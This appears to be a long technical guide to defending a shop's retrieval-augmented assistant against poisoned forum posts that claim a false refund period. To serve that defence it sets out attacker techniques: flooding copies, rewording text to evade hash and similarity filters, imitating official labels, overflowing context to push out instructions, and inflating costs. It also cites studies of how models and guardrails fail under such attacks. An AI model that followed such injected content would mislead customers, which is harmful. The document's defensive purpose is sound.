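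One way to correct for this is to add a term to the attention calculation that favors documents the model rates as relevant. Without further training, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four question sets from 28.7% to 31.4% for one model and from 26.4% to 30.2% for another. The advantage over ordinary prompting grew as the number of documents increased from 3 to 30.

The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Cao and colleagues included much larger ones, such as GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues' results are the better guide for a company that rents a capable model, and newer models may do even better. Such a company would find the correction hard to use, because it requires access to the model's internals. The correction might not help against the attack either, since a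 post that answers the question in one plain sentence would probably be rated highly relevant.

The shop can choose the number of slots by running a few hundred real customer questions at 5, 10, 20 and 40 slots, recording both the average accuracy and which answers get worse. If accuracy stops improving at 10, there is little reason to use 40.

### Why a chunk limit needs a token limit

Limiting the number of chunks is enough only if they are all about the same length. Suppose the shop drops its 400-token limit on each chunk and keeps only the overall budget of 4,000 tokens, which it fills in rank order. The attacker expands A1 to 2,200 tokens and leaves the other posts at 400. A1, A2, A3, H1 and A4 now use 3,800 tokens, so B1 doesn't fit. Four of the five admitted chunks are hostile, and they take up 3,400 of the 3,800 tokens. H2 has dropped out, so only one chunk now gives the correct period.

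The remedy is to set a maximum chunk length, c, as well as the number of slots, k, and a total budget of at least k × c. The shop's original settings meet this condition exactly, since 10 × 400 is 4,000. Every slot then has room for a full-length chunk, so no chunk can take another's space. If the budget is smaller than k × c, early chunks can leave too little room for later ones, and hostile chunks tend to come early.

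The software should apply the limit to the final text, just before it enters the prompt. Some systems search with small chunks and then replace each match with the whole page around it, to give the model more context. A check at the search stage would pass a 100-token match and miss the 5,000-token page that replaces it. The check should also count titles and author names, because forum users write those too. It should count tokens with the reader model's own tokenizer, since two texts of the same character length can differ a good deal in tokens.

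A token limit protects the room available to other chunks, but it doesn't weaken a claim that fits. When Zou and colleagues varied the length of the false passage in their hostile texts, the success rate hardly changed. A claim such as "Refunds run for 90 days" takes only a handful of tokens, so an attacker whose long post no longer fits can go back to short ones. The number of slots then limits how many of them get in.

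### Truncating, splitting or rejecting long chunks

When a chunk exceeds the limit, the software can cut off its end, split it into several chunks, or leave it out. The table shows what each option would do to the 2,200-token version of A1, with ten slots, a budget of 4,000 tokens, and every other chunk at 400 tokens. The result for splitting is for the worst case, in which every piece of A1 ranks where A1 did.

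| Treatment of A1 | Chunks in the prompt | Hostile chunks | Hostile tokens | P1 in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit per chunk | 5 | 4 | 3,400 of 3,800 | No |
| Truncate to 400 tokens | 10 | 6 | 2,400 of 4,000 | No |
| Split into pieces of up to 400 tokens | 10 | 9 | 3,400 of 3,800 | No |
| Reject | 10 | 5 | 2,000 of 4,000 | Yes, in the last slot |

Truncation is simple and brings the shop back to where it started, but it can harm honest documents. A cut could remove both the refund policy's 30-day rule and the exception for sale items that follows it, or only the exception. Losing only the exception may be worse, because the assistant would then confidently state a rule that is wrong for some customers. An attacker can keep a false claim from being cut by putting it in the first line, where retrievers tend to favor it anyway.

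Splitting preserves all the text, so it is the right treatment for the shop's own documents. In the worst case, it provides no defence, because the six pieces of A1 put the same 2,200 tokens in the prompt, in the same order, as having no limit per chunk. In practice, some pieces would probably rank lower, because parts of a long post are off topic.

The splitting has to happen before indexing, so that each piece gets its own embedding and is ranked on its own content. If the software splits a chunk after retrieval, the later pieces are admitted because the first one matched the query. Each piece should also keep an identifier for the post it came from, or a later limit on posts or accounts would count the six pieces as unrelated.

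Rejecting A1 gives the best result in the table, partly by luck, because it frees one place and P1 happened to be one place short. The attacker would respond by shortening the post. A rejection rule that applied to everything could also silently remove the shop's longest and most carefully written policy page. If the shop rejects anything, it should do so when the author submits the text, and tell the author why.

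The shop can treat official documents and forum posts differently. It can split official documents at their headings, keeping each rule in the same chunk as its exceptions, and have a person check the result. It can index only the first 400 tokens of each forum post, or set a maximum post length on the forum itself. No post can then take more than one slot, though some honest users will lose the end of a long post.

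### What long context costs

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day. Ten slots of 400 tokens add up to at most 40 million tokens of retrieved text a day, and fifty slots add up to at most 200 million. Computing time can grow faster than the amount of text, because each token in a standard language model attends to the tokens before it. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so five times as much text needs about 25 times as much of that computation.

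An attacker can exploit this just to raise the shop's costs, without trying to change the assistant's answers. Suppose the shop had no token limits and inserted the whole forum thread around each match. Someone could write a 50,000-token thread that ranks well for refund questions. If 1,000 customers a day ask about refunds, that thread adds 50 million tokens to the daily bill, more than all the retrieved text the assistant would normally use. The attacker doesn't have to ask the assistant anything, so limiting how many questions each visitor may ask wouldn't help.

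If the system admits at most k chunks of at most c tokens each, retrieved text can never exceed k × c tokens per question, whatever anyone posts. The shop can therefore work out its highest possible daily bill in advance.

The system should also limit how many times it fetches spare candidates. If an attacker has flooded a question with copies, a system that doubles its candidate list whenever too few chunks survive the filters could go from 50 candidates to 100, 200 and 400, all of which the reranker must process. One repeat fetch is a reasonable maximum. If too few chunks survive even then, the system should leave the remaining slots empty and log the question for someone to review.

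## Keeping core policy in the prompt

Limits on the number and length of chunks apply to every chunk, so the operator has to protect core policy separately. The shop's core policy consists of the standing instructions, which its software puts in every prompt, and the refund policy, which the retriever has to find in the collection. The instructions can be cut from a prompt that is too long, and the refund policy can rank too low to be included. Even if they reach the model, either can have little effect on the answer.

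| Failure | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions cut off | Compare the final prompt with the stored instructions | Set aside tokens for policy first and give retrieved text the remainder |
| Policy documents outranked | Look for P1 in the final prompt | Search for policy separately and put the results in reserved slots |
| Policy present but given little weight | Ask questions on which the policy and other chunks disagree | Fix the policy's position and label its authority |

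### When the prompt overflows

The standing instructions, the question, the retrieved text and the answer all share one context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. AWS's 2024 security post *Context window overflow* illustrates the danger of overfilling it, using a toy window of 20 tokens. The standing instructions tell a bot to be helpful and answer questions, and a user sends a long message telling it to call everyone a potato. Each extra token at the end pushes one out at the beginning, until only the user's instructions remain.

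AWS's *Break the context window barrier with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a model given too much text either rejects it or answers from incomplete information. The operator's software can also cut text from a prompt before sending it to the model. This can happen even when the model has a huge window, because applications often set a much lower limit of their own.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives a formula for the space that is really available:

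B = W − F − O

Here W is the limit, F is the fixed text (standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request), and O is the space reserved for the answer. Suppose the shop limits each request to 6,000 tokens:

| Part of the request | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Limit | 6,000 |
| Standing instructions | − 600 |
| Customer's question and earlier messages | − 800 |
| Space for the answer | − 600 |
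| **Left for retrieved text** | **4,000** |
| Two policy chunks of 400 | 800 |
| Eight other chunks of 400 | 3,200 |

A customer then pastes in a long email, and the customer's part grows from 800 to 2,000 tokens. With ten full chunks, the request comes to 7,200 tokens, 1,200 over the limit. Software that cuts from the beginning would delete all the standing instructions and the next 600 tokens. If the software budgeted for policy first, it would have 2,800 tokens left for retrieved text, enough for seven chunks. It would keep both policy chunks and drop three of the others.

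The software should therefore build the prompt in this order:

1. Count the standing instructions and the question, and set aside space for the answer.
2. Add the policy chunks. If they don't all fit, stop and pass the question to a member of staff.
3. Add other chunks in rank order, each one whole, until the next doesn't fit.
4. Before sending the prompt, check that the instructions and policy in it match the stored copies exactly.

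Stopping when the policy doesn't fit is safer than truncating it, which could cut off an exception. Keeping the prompt's parts separate for as long as possible also helps. *ContextPipe* (2026) describes a prompt assembler that stores each section with its own type and priority and joins the sections into one text only at the end.

When Santos-Grueiro compared ways of assembling prompts, all of them kept the policy as long as everything fitted. Once the text overflowed, plain truncation and running summaries lost the policy in 7 of 10 moderate cases and in all 10 severe ones. Pinning the policy, which means exempting it from trimming, preserved it every time. These were stress tests on synthetic workloads. The real agent logs in the study didn't overflow on their own, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is.

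### Long conversations

A chat assistant can also lose policy when a conversation grows long, because many systems then replace the earlier messages with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company. After some unrelated work, each model received a request that would break its rule. No model broke its rule while the rule's original text was still in context. After one summary, the models broke their rules in 30% of trials, almost always when the summary had dropped the rule.

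Rules in the system message, the block of standing instructions that the software sends with every request, were unaffected because the software didn't summarise that block. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user's message and by 33 points when they came from a tool's output.

Like the tool output, a retrieved policy chunk can be lost when the conversation is summarized. By the customer's fifth message, a summary might have reduced the P1 fetched for the first one to "customer asked about refunds". The shop should therefore search for policy again on every turn. It can also keep short rules in the system message permanently without using much of the context. Chen's pinned rules took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

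Losing a rule doesn't always change what a model does. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro saw no unsafe actions in 90 trials, and concluded that a missing policy isn't enough to show unsafe behaviour. The kind of rule may explain much of the difference. In Chen's experiment, summaries raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A 30-day refund period is an arbitrary rule, so a model can't work it out without seeing the policy.

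### A separate search for policy

Careful budgeting doesn't help P1 if the retriever never selects it. P1 missed the shop's prompt because six forum posts outranked it, so it needs a search in which forum posts don't compete:

1. Store official documents in their own index, or mark them with a field that only the shop's loading software can write.
2. Search those documents with the customer's question, and put the best two chunks in reserved slots, which only core policy may fill.
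3. If no policy chunk is similar enough to the question, leave the slots empty. A question about shoe sizes doesn't need the refund policy.
4. Search the whole collection as before, skip any chunk that already has a reserved slot, and fill the other eight slots from the rest.

Under the ordinary condition, r + h ≤ k, every hostile chunk above P1 counts against it. With s reserved slots, the condition becomes

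p ≤ s

where p is P1's rank among official chunks alone. The number of hostile chunks has dropped out of the condition, so an attacker can't push P1 out by posting more.

In the shop, P1 and P2 take the two reserved slots. The other eight go to the top eight candidates, which are the same six hostile posts plus H1 and H2. F1 and F2, from honest forum users, lose their places because reserved slots displace the lowest-ranked chunks, and the attacker's posts are at the top of the ranking.

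| Reserved slots | Hostile chunks in the prompt | Chunks giving 90 days | Chunks giving 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 (P1) | 6 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 (P1 and P2) | 6 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 (P1, P2 and a policy chunk with no refund period) | 6 of 10 | 6 | 2 |

A third reserved slot makes the count worse because it pushes out H2, which gives the right period. One slot would work as well as two here only if the policy search always ranked P1 above P2, whereas two slots allow for one mistake in that search.

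### Following instructions in a long context

The shop's prompt now contains the rule, alongside six posts that contradict it. The shop can use the standing instructions to tell the model to take refund periods only from the refund policy, but the model might not follow them.

Retrieved text can weaken a model's existing habits even when the text is harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Retrieval raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B from 0.3% to 9.2%, and most of these answers came with safe paragraphs. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more tended to make it worse. The models also often added their own knowledge after being told to use only the documents, an instruction many operators rely on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held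 up much better than the rest. All eleven models are old now, and refusing harmful questions is a different task from applying a refund policy.

More recent work suggests that the wording of a rule matters. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session. Some required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. With Mistral Large 3, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model included the incident number every time. Of the four models with detailed results, three showed this gap, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

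The extra text in that experiment consisted of tool descriptions, and contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens. Neutral filler of similar length did much less damage in the two models Gamage tested with it, so the content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length. The models read the rules from a file early in the session, so the result is more relevant to retrieved policy than to instructions in a system message.

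The newest models seem to follow standing rules well in long sessions, though some are less reliable when the sessions are harder. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models standing rules in long coding sessions, some of which grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. Six followed the rules in more than 99% of replies, and the seventh, Muse Wonder, did so in about 80%. On harder sessions, compliance ranged from 80% to 99%.

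However, the example they give is a rule to end every reply with a reference code. Gamage found that even models that broke prohibitions still followed requirements like this one. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that current models keep to a prohibition like "never take a refund period from the forum". The shop could word its rule as a requirement instead, such as "When you give a refund period, quote it from the refund policy." Neither study tested whether such rewording helps, but it is easy to try.

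Quoting may also help counter the drop in performance that comes with longer inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did between 13.9% and 85% worse on maths, coding and question answering as inputs grew, even though they could find all the relevant information. It proposes having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem. Cao and colleagues found better accuracy with more Wikipedia chunks, but the two findings are compatible because extra chunks can supply answers that were missing before.

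None of these experiments tested an operator's policy against several retrieved chunks that contradict it. The shop would have to run that test itself, with P1 and the six hostile posts in the prompt.

### Checking the answer

Some operators add a guardrail, a second model that judges whether a question or an answer is acceptable. Retrieved text can mislead this model too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guardrail models on harmful questions and on other models' answers to them. Adding five Wikipedia documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions and 8.4% of those on answers. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% had been right before. One document was enough to cause many of the changes, and further documents added few.

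Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents produced fewer changes overall, but for four of the five guardrails judging questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Leaving out whatever the guardrail doesn't need is safer. A guardrail that checks the shop's refund answers needs the answer and P1, but no forum posts.

Ordinary code may be better than a second model for a rule this simple. Santos-Grueiro recommends enforcing structured rules in code at the moment a system acts. The shop could extract any refund period from the answer and hold the answer back if the period isn't 30 days. This check would sometimes stop a correct answer, such as one explaining that a 90-day claim on the forum is wrong, so the shop should send held answers to staff instead of discarding them.

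### Position and labels

Much of the advice about where to put important text goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which found that models used text at the beginning or end of a prompt better than text in the middle. The effect still appears in controlled tests, but it is small. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) moved one relevant passage through five positions among mostly harmless text. Accuracy was 81% when the passage came first, 79% when it came second and 83% when it came last. Adding one passage that looked relevant but lacked the answer lowered accuracy more, by about 6 points.

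No ordering they tried did significantly better than random shuffling on real search results. They argue that retrievers rank helpful and misleading passages highly together, so moving the top results to the best positions promotes both. The shop has an advantage because it knows which chunks are policy and can move only those. Misleading passages also did more harm at either end of the prompt than in the middle. Putting P2 first among the chunks and P1 last would keep the hostile posts away from both ends.

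In longer inputs, the end is probably the better position. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the weakness in the middle is strongest in short inputs, while in long ones accuracy falls when the relevant text comes early. Current models may depend less on position when they only have to find a fact. In Busch and colleagues' sessions, recall of facts from many turns earlier was close to perfect. Unlike P1, which has six rivals, those facts had none. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that models also differ in how they weigh positions, so the shop should repeat its tests when it changes models. Placing P1 directly before the question is a sensible default, but it is unlikely to gain more than a few points.

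Labels deal with the conflict more directly. Even a model that tends to follow official sources can do so only if the context shows which chunks are official. The software could label P1 "Official refund policy, in force since 1 March 2026" and A1 "Forum post, not checked by staff". The standing instructions would then include a rule that the official policy applies whenever chunks conflict.

Research on agents' memory gives some support for this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when memory systems condensed old notes, they kept a claim but lost the limits on its authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the unauthorized actions that followed. Labels may work less well against the shop's attacker, because a forum post isn't a condensed note.

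The software has to write these labels from the source field in the index and remove anything in a chunk's text that imitates them. Otherwise A1 could open with "Official refund policy", much as a commenter could imitate official authors in Ask Astro.

### Outdated or wrongly chosen policy

Reserved slots protect mistakes in the policy library as much as correct policy. Suppose the shop's refund period was 14 days until last year, and the old page is still in the library. It uses nearly the same words as P1, so the two pages could take both reserved slots. The prompt would then contain three different refund periods, two of them with an official label. Without reserved slots, the old page might have ranked too low to be included.

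An update therefore has to remove the old policy as well as add the new one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar problem in agents' memory. After facts changed, systems that only added notes did worse than systems with no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted notes stayed accurate.

Each policy chunk should carry the dates between which it applies. The policy search should filter by those dates rather than by the chunk's age, because a five-year-old policy may still be in force and a month-old one may not. A customer who bought shoes before a policy changed may still be entitled to the old terms, so the filter should use the order date instead of today's date when the assistant has it.

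The search can also pick a current policy that doesn't settle the question. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) gives the example of an action that needs approval under two policies, the first of which allows it and the second of which forbids it. If the software presents only the first, the component that applies the rules allows the action, which is correct under that policy, and its log shows no error. Suppose the shop has a separate page that excludes sale items from refunds. A customer asks about a jacket without mentioning that it was on sale, and the search returns P1 and P2 but not that page. The assistant then promises a refund within 30 days, with an accurate citation.

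Requiring a higher similarity score wouldn't prevent this, since P1 matches the question very well. The policy team should record which rules have exceptions, and the software should fetch a rule and its exceptions together. If the exceptions need a third slot, the shop should add one to the total, because taking it from the other chunks would push out H2. For the few subjects where a mistake is expensive, the team can also hand-pick policy chunks to include with every question on that subject. With the exception in the prompt, the assistant can ask whether the jacket was on sale before it answers.

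## Removing repeated chunks

With two reserved slots, the shop's prompt contains the refund policy, but six of the other eight slots still hold hostile posts. Two of those posts, A2 and A3, repeat A1 word for word, so the software can drop them and give their slots to the next candidates. But a filter broad enough to catch reworded posts, such as A4 and B1, will also remove some honest text.

### How repetition changes a model's answer

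Saving space is reason enough to remove copies, but copies also make a model more likely to adopt the claim they repeat. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models. They built 7,440 pairs of small tables about invented people, buildings and products, so the models couldn't rely on their training. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

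For each pair, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave each version, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. The difference shows how much the sources changed the answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. This somewhat supports the shop's practice of labelling P1 as official and A1 as a forum post.

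The researchers then gave the less trusted version more backing. One table came from a government body, and social media accounts backed the other in three different arrangements. The shift is the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with the same conflict without the extra backing.

| Backing for the social media version | Shift | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
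| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 | Government |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.04 | Social media |

Adding a second copy of the table moved the answer by 30 points, even though it came from the same account, while adding a second account made little difference when the table appeared only once. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. In the shop, an official label on P1 may not outweigh A1 and its two copies.

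Schuster and colleagues prompted the models to assess the credibility of each source and warned them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The warning moved answers back towards the government body, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the test, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. When they combined this training with a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 for conflicts between government and social media. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to kinds of source that weren't in the training data. But this result is for one small model, and removing the copies is simpler than retraining, which a company that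 rents its model usually can't do in this way.

These experiments show that repetition influences a model, but they don't show how often the shop's assistant would tell a customer "90 days". The models had to pick one of two versions and couldn't reply that the sources disagreed. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" in a separate test, most models still picked a version most of the time. But that test had no repeated tables, so we don't know how many models would decline to answer when they see copies.

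### Exact copies

Software can find exact copies with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do. The loading software can use it like this:

1. Set aside everything that isn't part of the message, such as the author's name, the date and the post number.
2. Put the rest in lower case, and remove punctuation and extra spaces.
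3. Hash the result and look for the code among those already stored.
4. If the code is there, don't index the text again. Add the new post's author and address to the existing entry.

The first step matters because A1, A2 and A3 have different dates. If the software hashed each post with its date, the three codes would differ and the filter would find no copies.

Hashing takes little compute and makes almost no mistakes, but changing one word is enough to get past it. In *POISONCRAFT*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a hash filter against their own attack, which makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent website. With one of their two retrievers, the attack succeeded on 31.88% of the test questions from Natural Questions and 96.41% of those from HotpotQA, with or without the filter. The hostile texts all differed from one another, so the filter removed none of them.

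Hashing is still worth including because it forces an attacker who wants all ten slots to use ten different texts instead of repeating one, though a language model can write them in a minute.

### Overlapping words

To catch copies with small changes, software can measure how many words two chunks share. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two chunks. The top of the fraction counts the words that appear in both, and the bottom counts the words that appear in either. The result ranges from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical sets of words. The filter treats two chunks as repeats when their overlap reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.60. Studies often count tokens instead of words.

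Short sentences show the weakness of this method. The table compares three sentences with "Refunds run for 90 days":

| Compared sentence | Shared words | Words in either | Overlap | A repeat at 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds run for 90 days | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Refunds run for 30 days | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | Yes |
| You can get your money back up to 90 days after buying | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | No |

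The filter matches the sentence that contradicts the claim and misses the one that repeats it. In longer chunks, changing a single figure affects the overlap even less. If two chunks each contain 150 distinct words and differ in only one, their overlap is 149 / 151, or 0.99. A forum post that copied the whole refund policy but changed 30 to 90 would therefore look almost identical to the original.

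The shop can easily compare every pair of chunks on a candidate list, since 17 candidates make only 136 pairs. A collection of a million chunks makes about 500 billion pairs, so filters for a whole index use MinHash, which stores a short signature for each chunk. The software uses these signatures to look up likely matches and estimate their overlap, instead of checking every pair.

*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) tested hashing and MinHash on collections that included a political speech, encyclopedia articles, chat logs, and financial and medical texts. Both filters removed only a small part of the index, even though splitting documents into overlapping chunks had created much repetition. Part of the reason may be that the overlap between neighbouring chunks can fall well below a threshold of 0.60. For example,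 two 400-token chunks that share 200 tokens have an overlap of about 200 / 600, or 0.33, if no other words recur.

A more precise method is to use each chunk's position in its document to join such neighbours and print the shared part once. This takes 600 tokens instead of 800. The joined text should still count as two slots, or joining would become a way around the limit on chunk length.

### Similar meaning

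A filter can find reworded repeats by comparing the chunks' embeddings and treating two chunks as repeats when their similarity reaches a threshold. The embeddings are already in the index, so this adds little computation.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how well these filters find hostile text. For each of 500 questions, they prepared six hostile texts that supported the same wrong answer, once with almost identical wording and once with different wording. They also ran the embedding filter on pairs of honest passages about the same topic to see how often it would wrongly treat them as repeats.

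| Filter and threshold | Groups of copies flagged | Reworded groups flagged | Honest pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not given |
| Embedding similarity, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% for word overlap is less informative than it looks because Lee and Kim discarded groups whose texts overlapped by more than 0.60 when they built the benchmark. That left almost nothing for a filter set at 0.60 to find. The reworded texts in this test overlapped by 0.27 on average. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, but without a false-positive figure we can't tell how much honest text it would also have removed.

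For embeddings, a threshold of 0.95 is a worse compromise than it seems, because each question involves many pairs. The shop's candidate list has ten honest chunks, which make 45 pairs. If they matched as often as the honest pairs in the test, this one question would produce about five false matches at a threshold of 0.90 and about one at 0.95. At 0.99, there would be about one for every eleven such questions. The shop's real figures would probably be worse, since its ten chunks are all about refunds.

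The detection figures use a different unit, whole groups of six texts. A flag on a group doesn't show how many of the six the filter would remove, so 85.8% may overstate the share of hostile chunks it keeps out of the prompt.

Differences in wording can also weaken filters that use several signals. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a filter comparing embeddings and wording let through 42.9% of retrieved hostile chunks, but 90.5% when the chunks had little wording in common.

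Filtering by meaning can make retrieval worse even without an attacker. Berdyugina and colleagues found that strict thresholds left retrieval almost unchanged but removed few chunks. Looser thresholds shrank the index more, but the five retrieved chunks then covered less of the text needed to answer the question. On several collections, the best compromise was a filter that removed chunks naming exactly the same people, places, organisations and dates as another chunk. It cut the index by 27% to 36% in the configurations they highlight, with little loss in retrieval.

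For each question, the researchers also worked out the best five chunks that any retriever could have chosen from the index. This best possible result got worse after some kinds of filtering, including filtering by name, so some of the deleted chunks had contained useful information. The shop's refund rule and its exception for sale items, for example, might mention exactly the same names and dates, and the filter could delete one of them. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

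Encoders spread their similarity scores differently, so the shop can't adopt 0.95 from Lee and Kim's table without testing it. A score of 0.95 may mean that two texts are nearly identical with one encoder, but only that both are about refunds with another. A better method is to have someone mark the real repeats in a few hundred pairs of the shop's own chunks, then choose the threshold that best separates them from the other pairs. The sample should include pairs that differ only in a figure or a "not", since confusing those does the most harm.

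### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) lowers a chunk's score the more it resembles the chunks already chosen, whereas a threshold either removes a chunk or keeps it. *AdaGReS* (2025), a paper on choosing chunks for a limited token budget, describes MMR as widely used in RAG systems, which otherwise tend to return near-duplicates.

The software chooses one chunk at a time. At each step it picks the candidate d with the highest value of

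λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s), for s in S

Here q is the question, S is the set of chunks already chosen, and sim is a measure of similarity. The first part of the formula raises a chunk's score for relevance to the question, and the second lowers it for similarity to the closest chunk already chosen. The operator sets λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the penalty disappears and MMR gives the ordinary ranking.

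Suppose the software has chosen A1 and must now choose a second chunk. The similarities below are invented but plausible. H1 is close to A1 because both give a refund period. F1, an honest post about refunds in general, is less close because it gives no period.

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to A1 | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
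| A2 (copy of A1) | 0.90 | 1.00 | **0.710** | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| H1 (30 days) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.702 | **0.524** | 0.346 |
| A4 (reworded A1) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.326 |
| F1 (no period) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.520 | **0.380** |

At λ = 0.9, A2 scores 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.71, the highest in the column, so the software would choose an exact copy of the chunk it has just picked. At 0.8 it chooses the help centre's page, by a margin of 0.004. At 0.7 it chooses F1, which doesn't answer the question.

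MMR therefore makes the selected chunks more varied, but not necessarily more accurate. It penalizes H1 for resembling A1, although H1 contradicts A1 on the only fact that matters. MMR also selects the highest-ranked chunk before applying any penalty, so an attacker's post that ranks first gets in at full score and then lowers the scores of honest chunks about the same rule.

If the shop uses MMR, it should delete exact copies first, because MMR only postpones them and can still select them once the better candidates run out. The shop also has to decide whether P1 and P2, in their reserved slots, count as already chosen. If they do, the hostile posts lose points for resembling the policy, but so do H1 and H2, which confirm the policy. Testing both settings on real questions would show which works better.

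### Copies and reworded repeats compared

Lee and Kim also tested how each kind of repeat affects answers. They gave one reader model, Qwen2.5 72B, ten chunks for each of the 500 questions. Six were hostile, two supported the correct answer, and two were filler. They fixed the positions in advance, so ranking could not affect the results. The two runs differed only in whether the six hostile chunks were copies or reworded versions.

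They sorted the model's responses into four outcomes: the correct answer, the attacker's answer (which they call hijack), declining to answer (abstention), and any other answer (drift).

| Outcome | Six copies | Six reworded texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The attack success rate of 4.0% understates the harm copies do, because the model gave slightly fewer correct answers with copies than with reworded texts. Without hostile text, it answered between 43.5% and 46.7% of the full benchmark's 2,982 questions correctly, depending on the retriever. That isn't an exact baseline for these 500 questions, but accuracy with copies was much lower. An attacker who only wants to stop the shop's assistant from giving the 30-day rule could do it with copies.

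Some of the "other" answers were probably correct. The scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a right answer in unexpected wording could count as drift. One of the researchers checked 250 answers that had counted as drift in prompts without hostile text and found the correct answer in 15.2% of them.

Reworded texts were more than five times as likely as identical copies to produce the attacker's answer. The reader model may treat reworded texts as separate evidence and six identical passages as a fault in the prompt, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also covers only one reader model and one ratio of hostile to correct text, and Lee and Kim warn that the size of the difference depends on the ratio.

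Lee and Kim made a different comparison from Schuster and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared a text printed twice with the same text printed once, and found that a single extra copy could reverse a model's preference. Lee and Kim always used six hostile texts, and compared copying with rewording. They had no run with a single hostile text, so their results can't show how much the other five copies added.

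The results also depend on which answers the model can give. The models in the table experiment had two options, so any probability that the government's version lost went to the other one. Lee and Kim's model could also decline or give a different answer, and with copies it did one or the other 79.6% of the time. If it had been forced to choose between the correct answer and the attacker's, it would have chosen the attacker's in some of those cases. The results are consistent if copies draw a model away from the correct answer and the available options determine what it answers instead. The shop's assistant writes its answers freely, so the four outcomes better indicate what its customers would see.

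On the full benchmark, with reworded hostile texts in the same six positions, two reader models gave the attacker's answer at almost the same rate, 21.2% for Qwen2.5 72B and 21.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. But Qwen declined to answer 36.0% of the questions and GPT-OSS only 19.5%, with other answers making up most of the difference. Part of that gap came from GPT-OSS answers that exceeded the length limit and were counted as drift. Even so, a shop that would rather have its assistant decline to answer than give a wrong refund period should record all four outcomes when it compares models.

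### Which copy to keep

When a filter finds two matching chunks, it commonly keeps the higher-ranked one. This choice makes no difference for A1 and its copies, but when near-duplicates come from different sources, it can determine which refund period reaches the customer.

Suppose the attacker pastes the refund policy into a forum post and changes 30 days to 90. The filter measures an overlap of 0.99. If the forum post ranks higher, the filter keeps it and deletes the real policy, P1. Reserved slots protect P1 if the software fills them before it looks for repeats, but not if a filter has already deleted P1 from the index.

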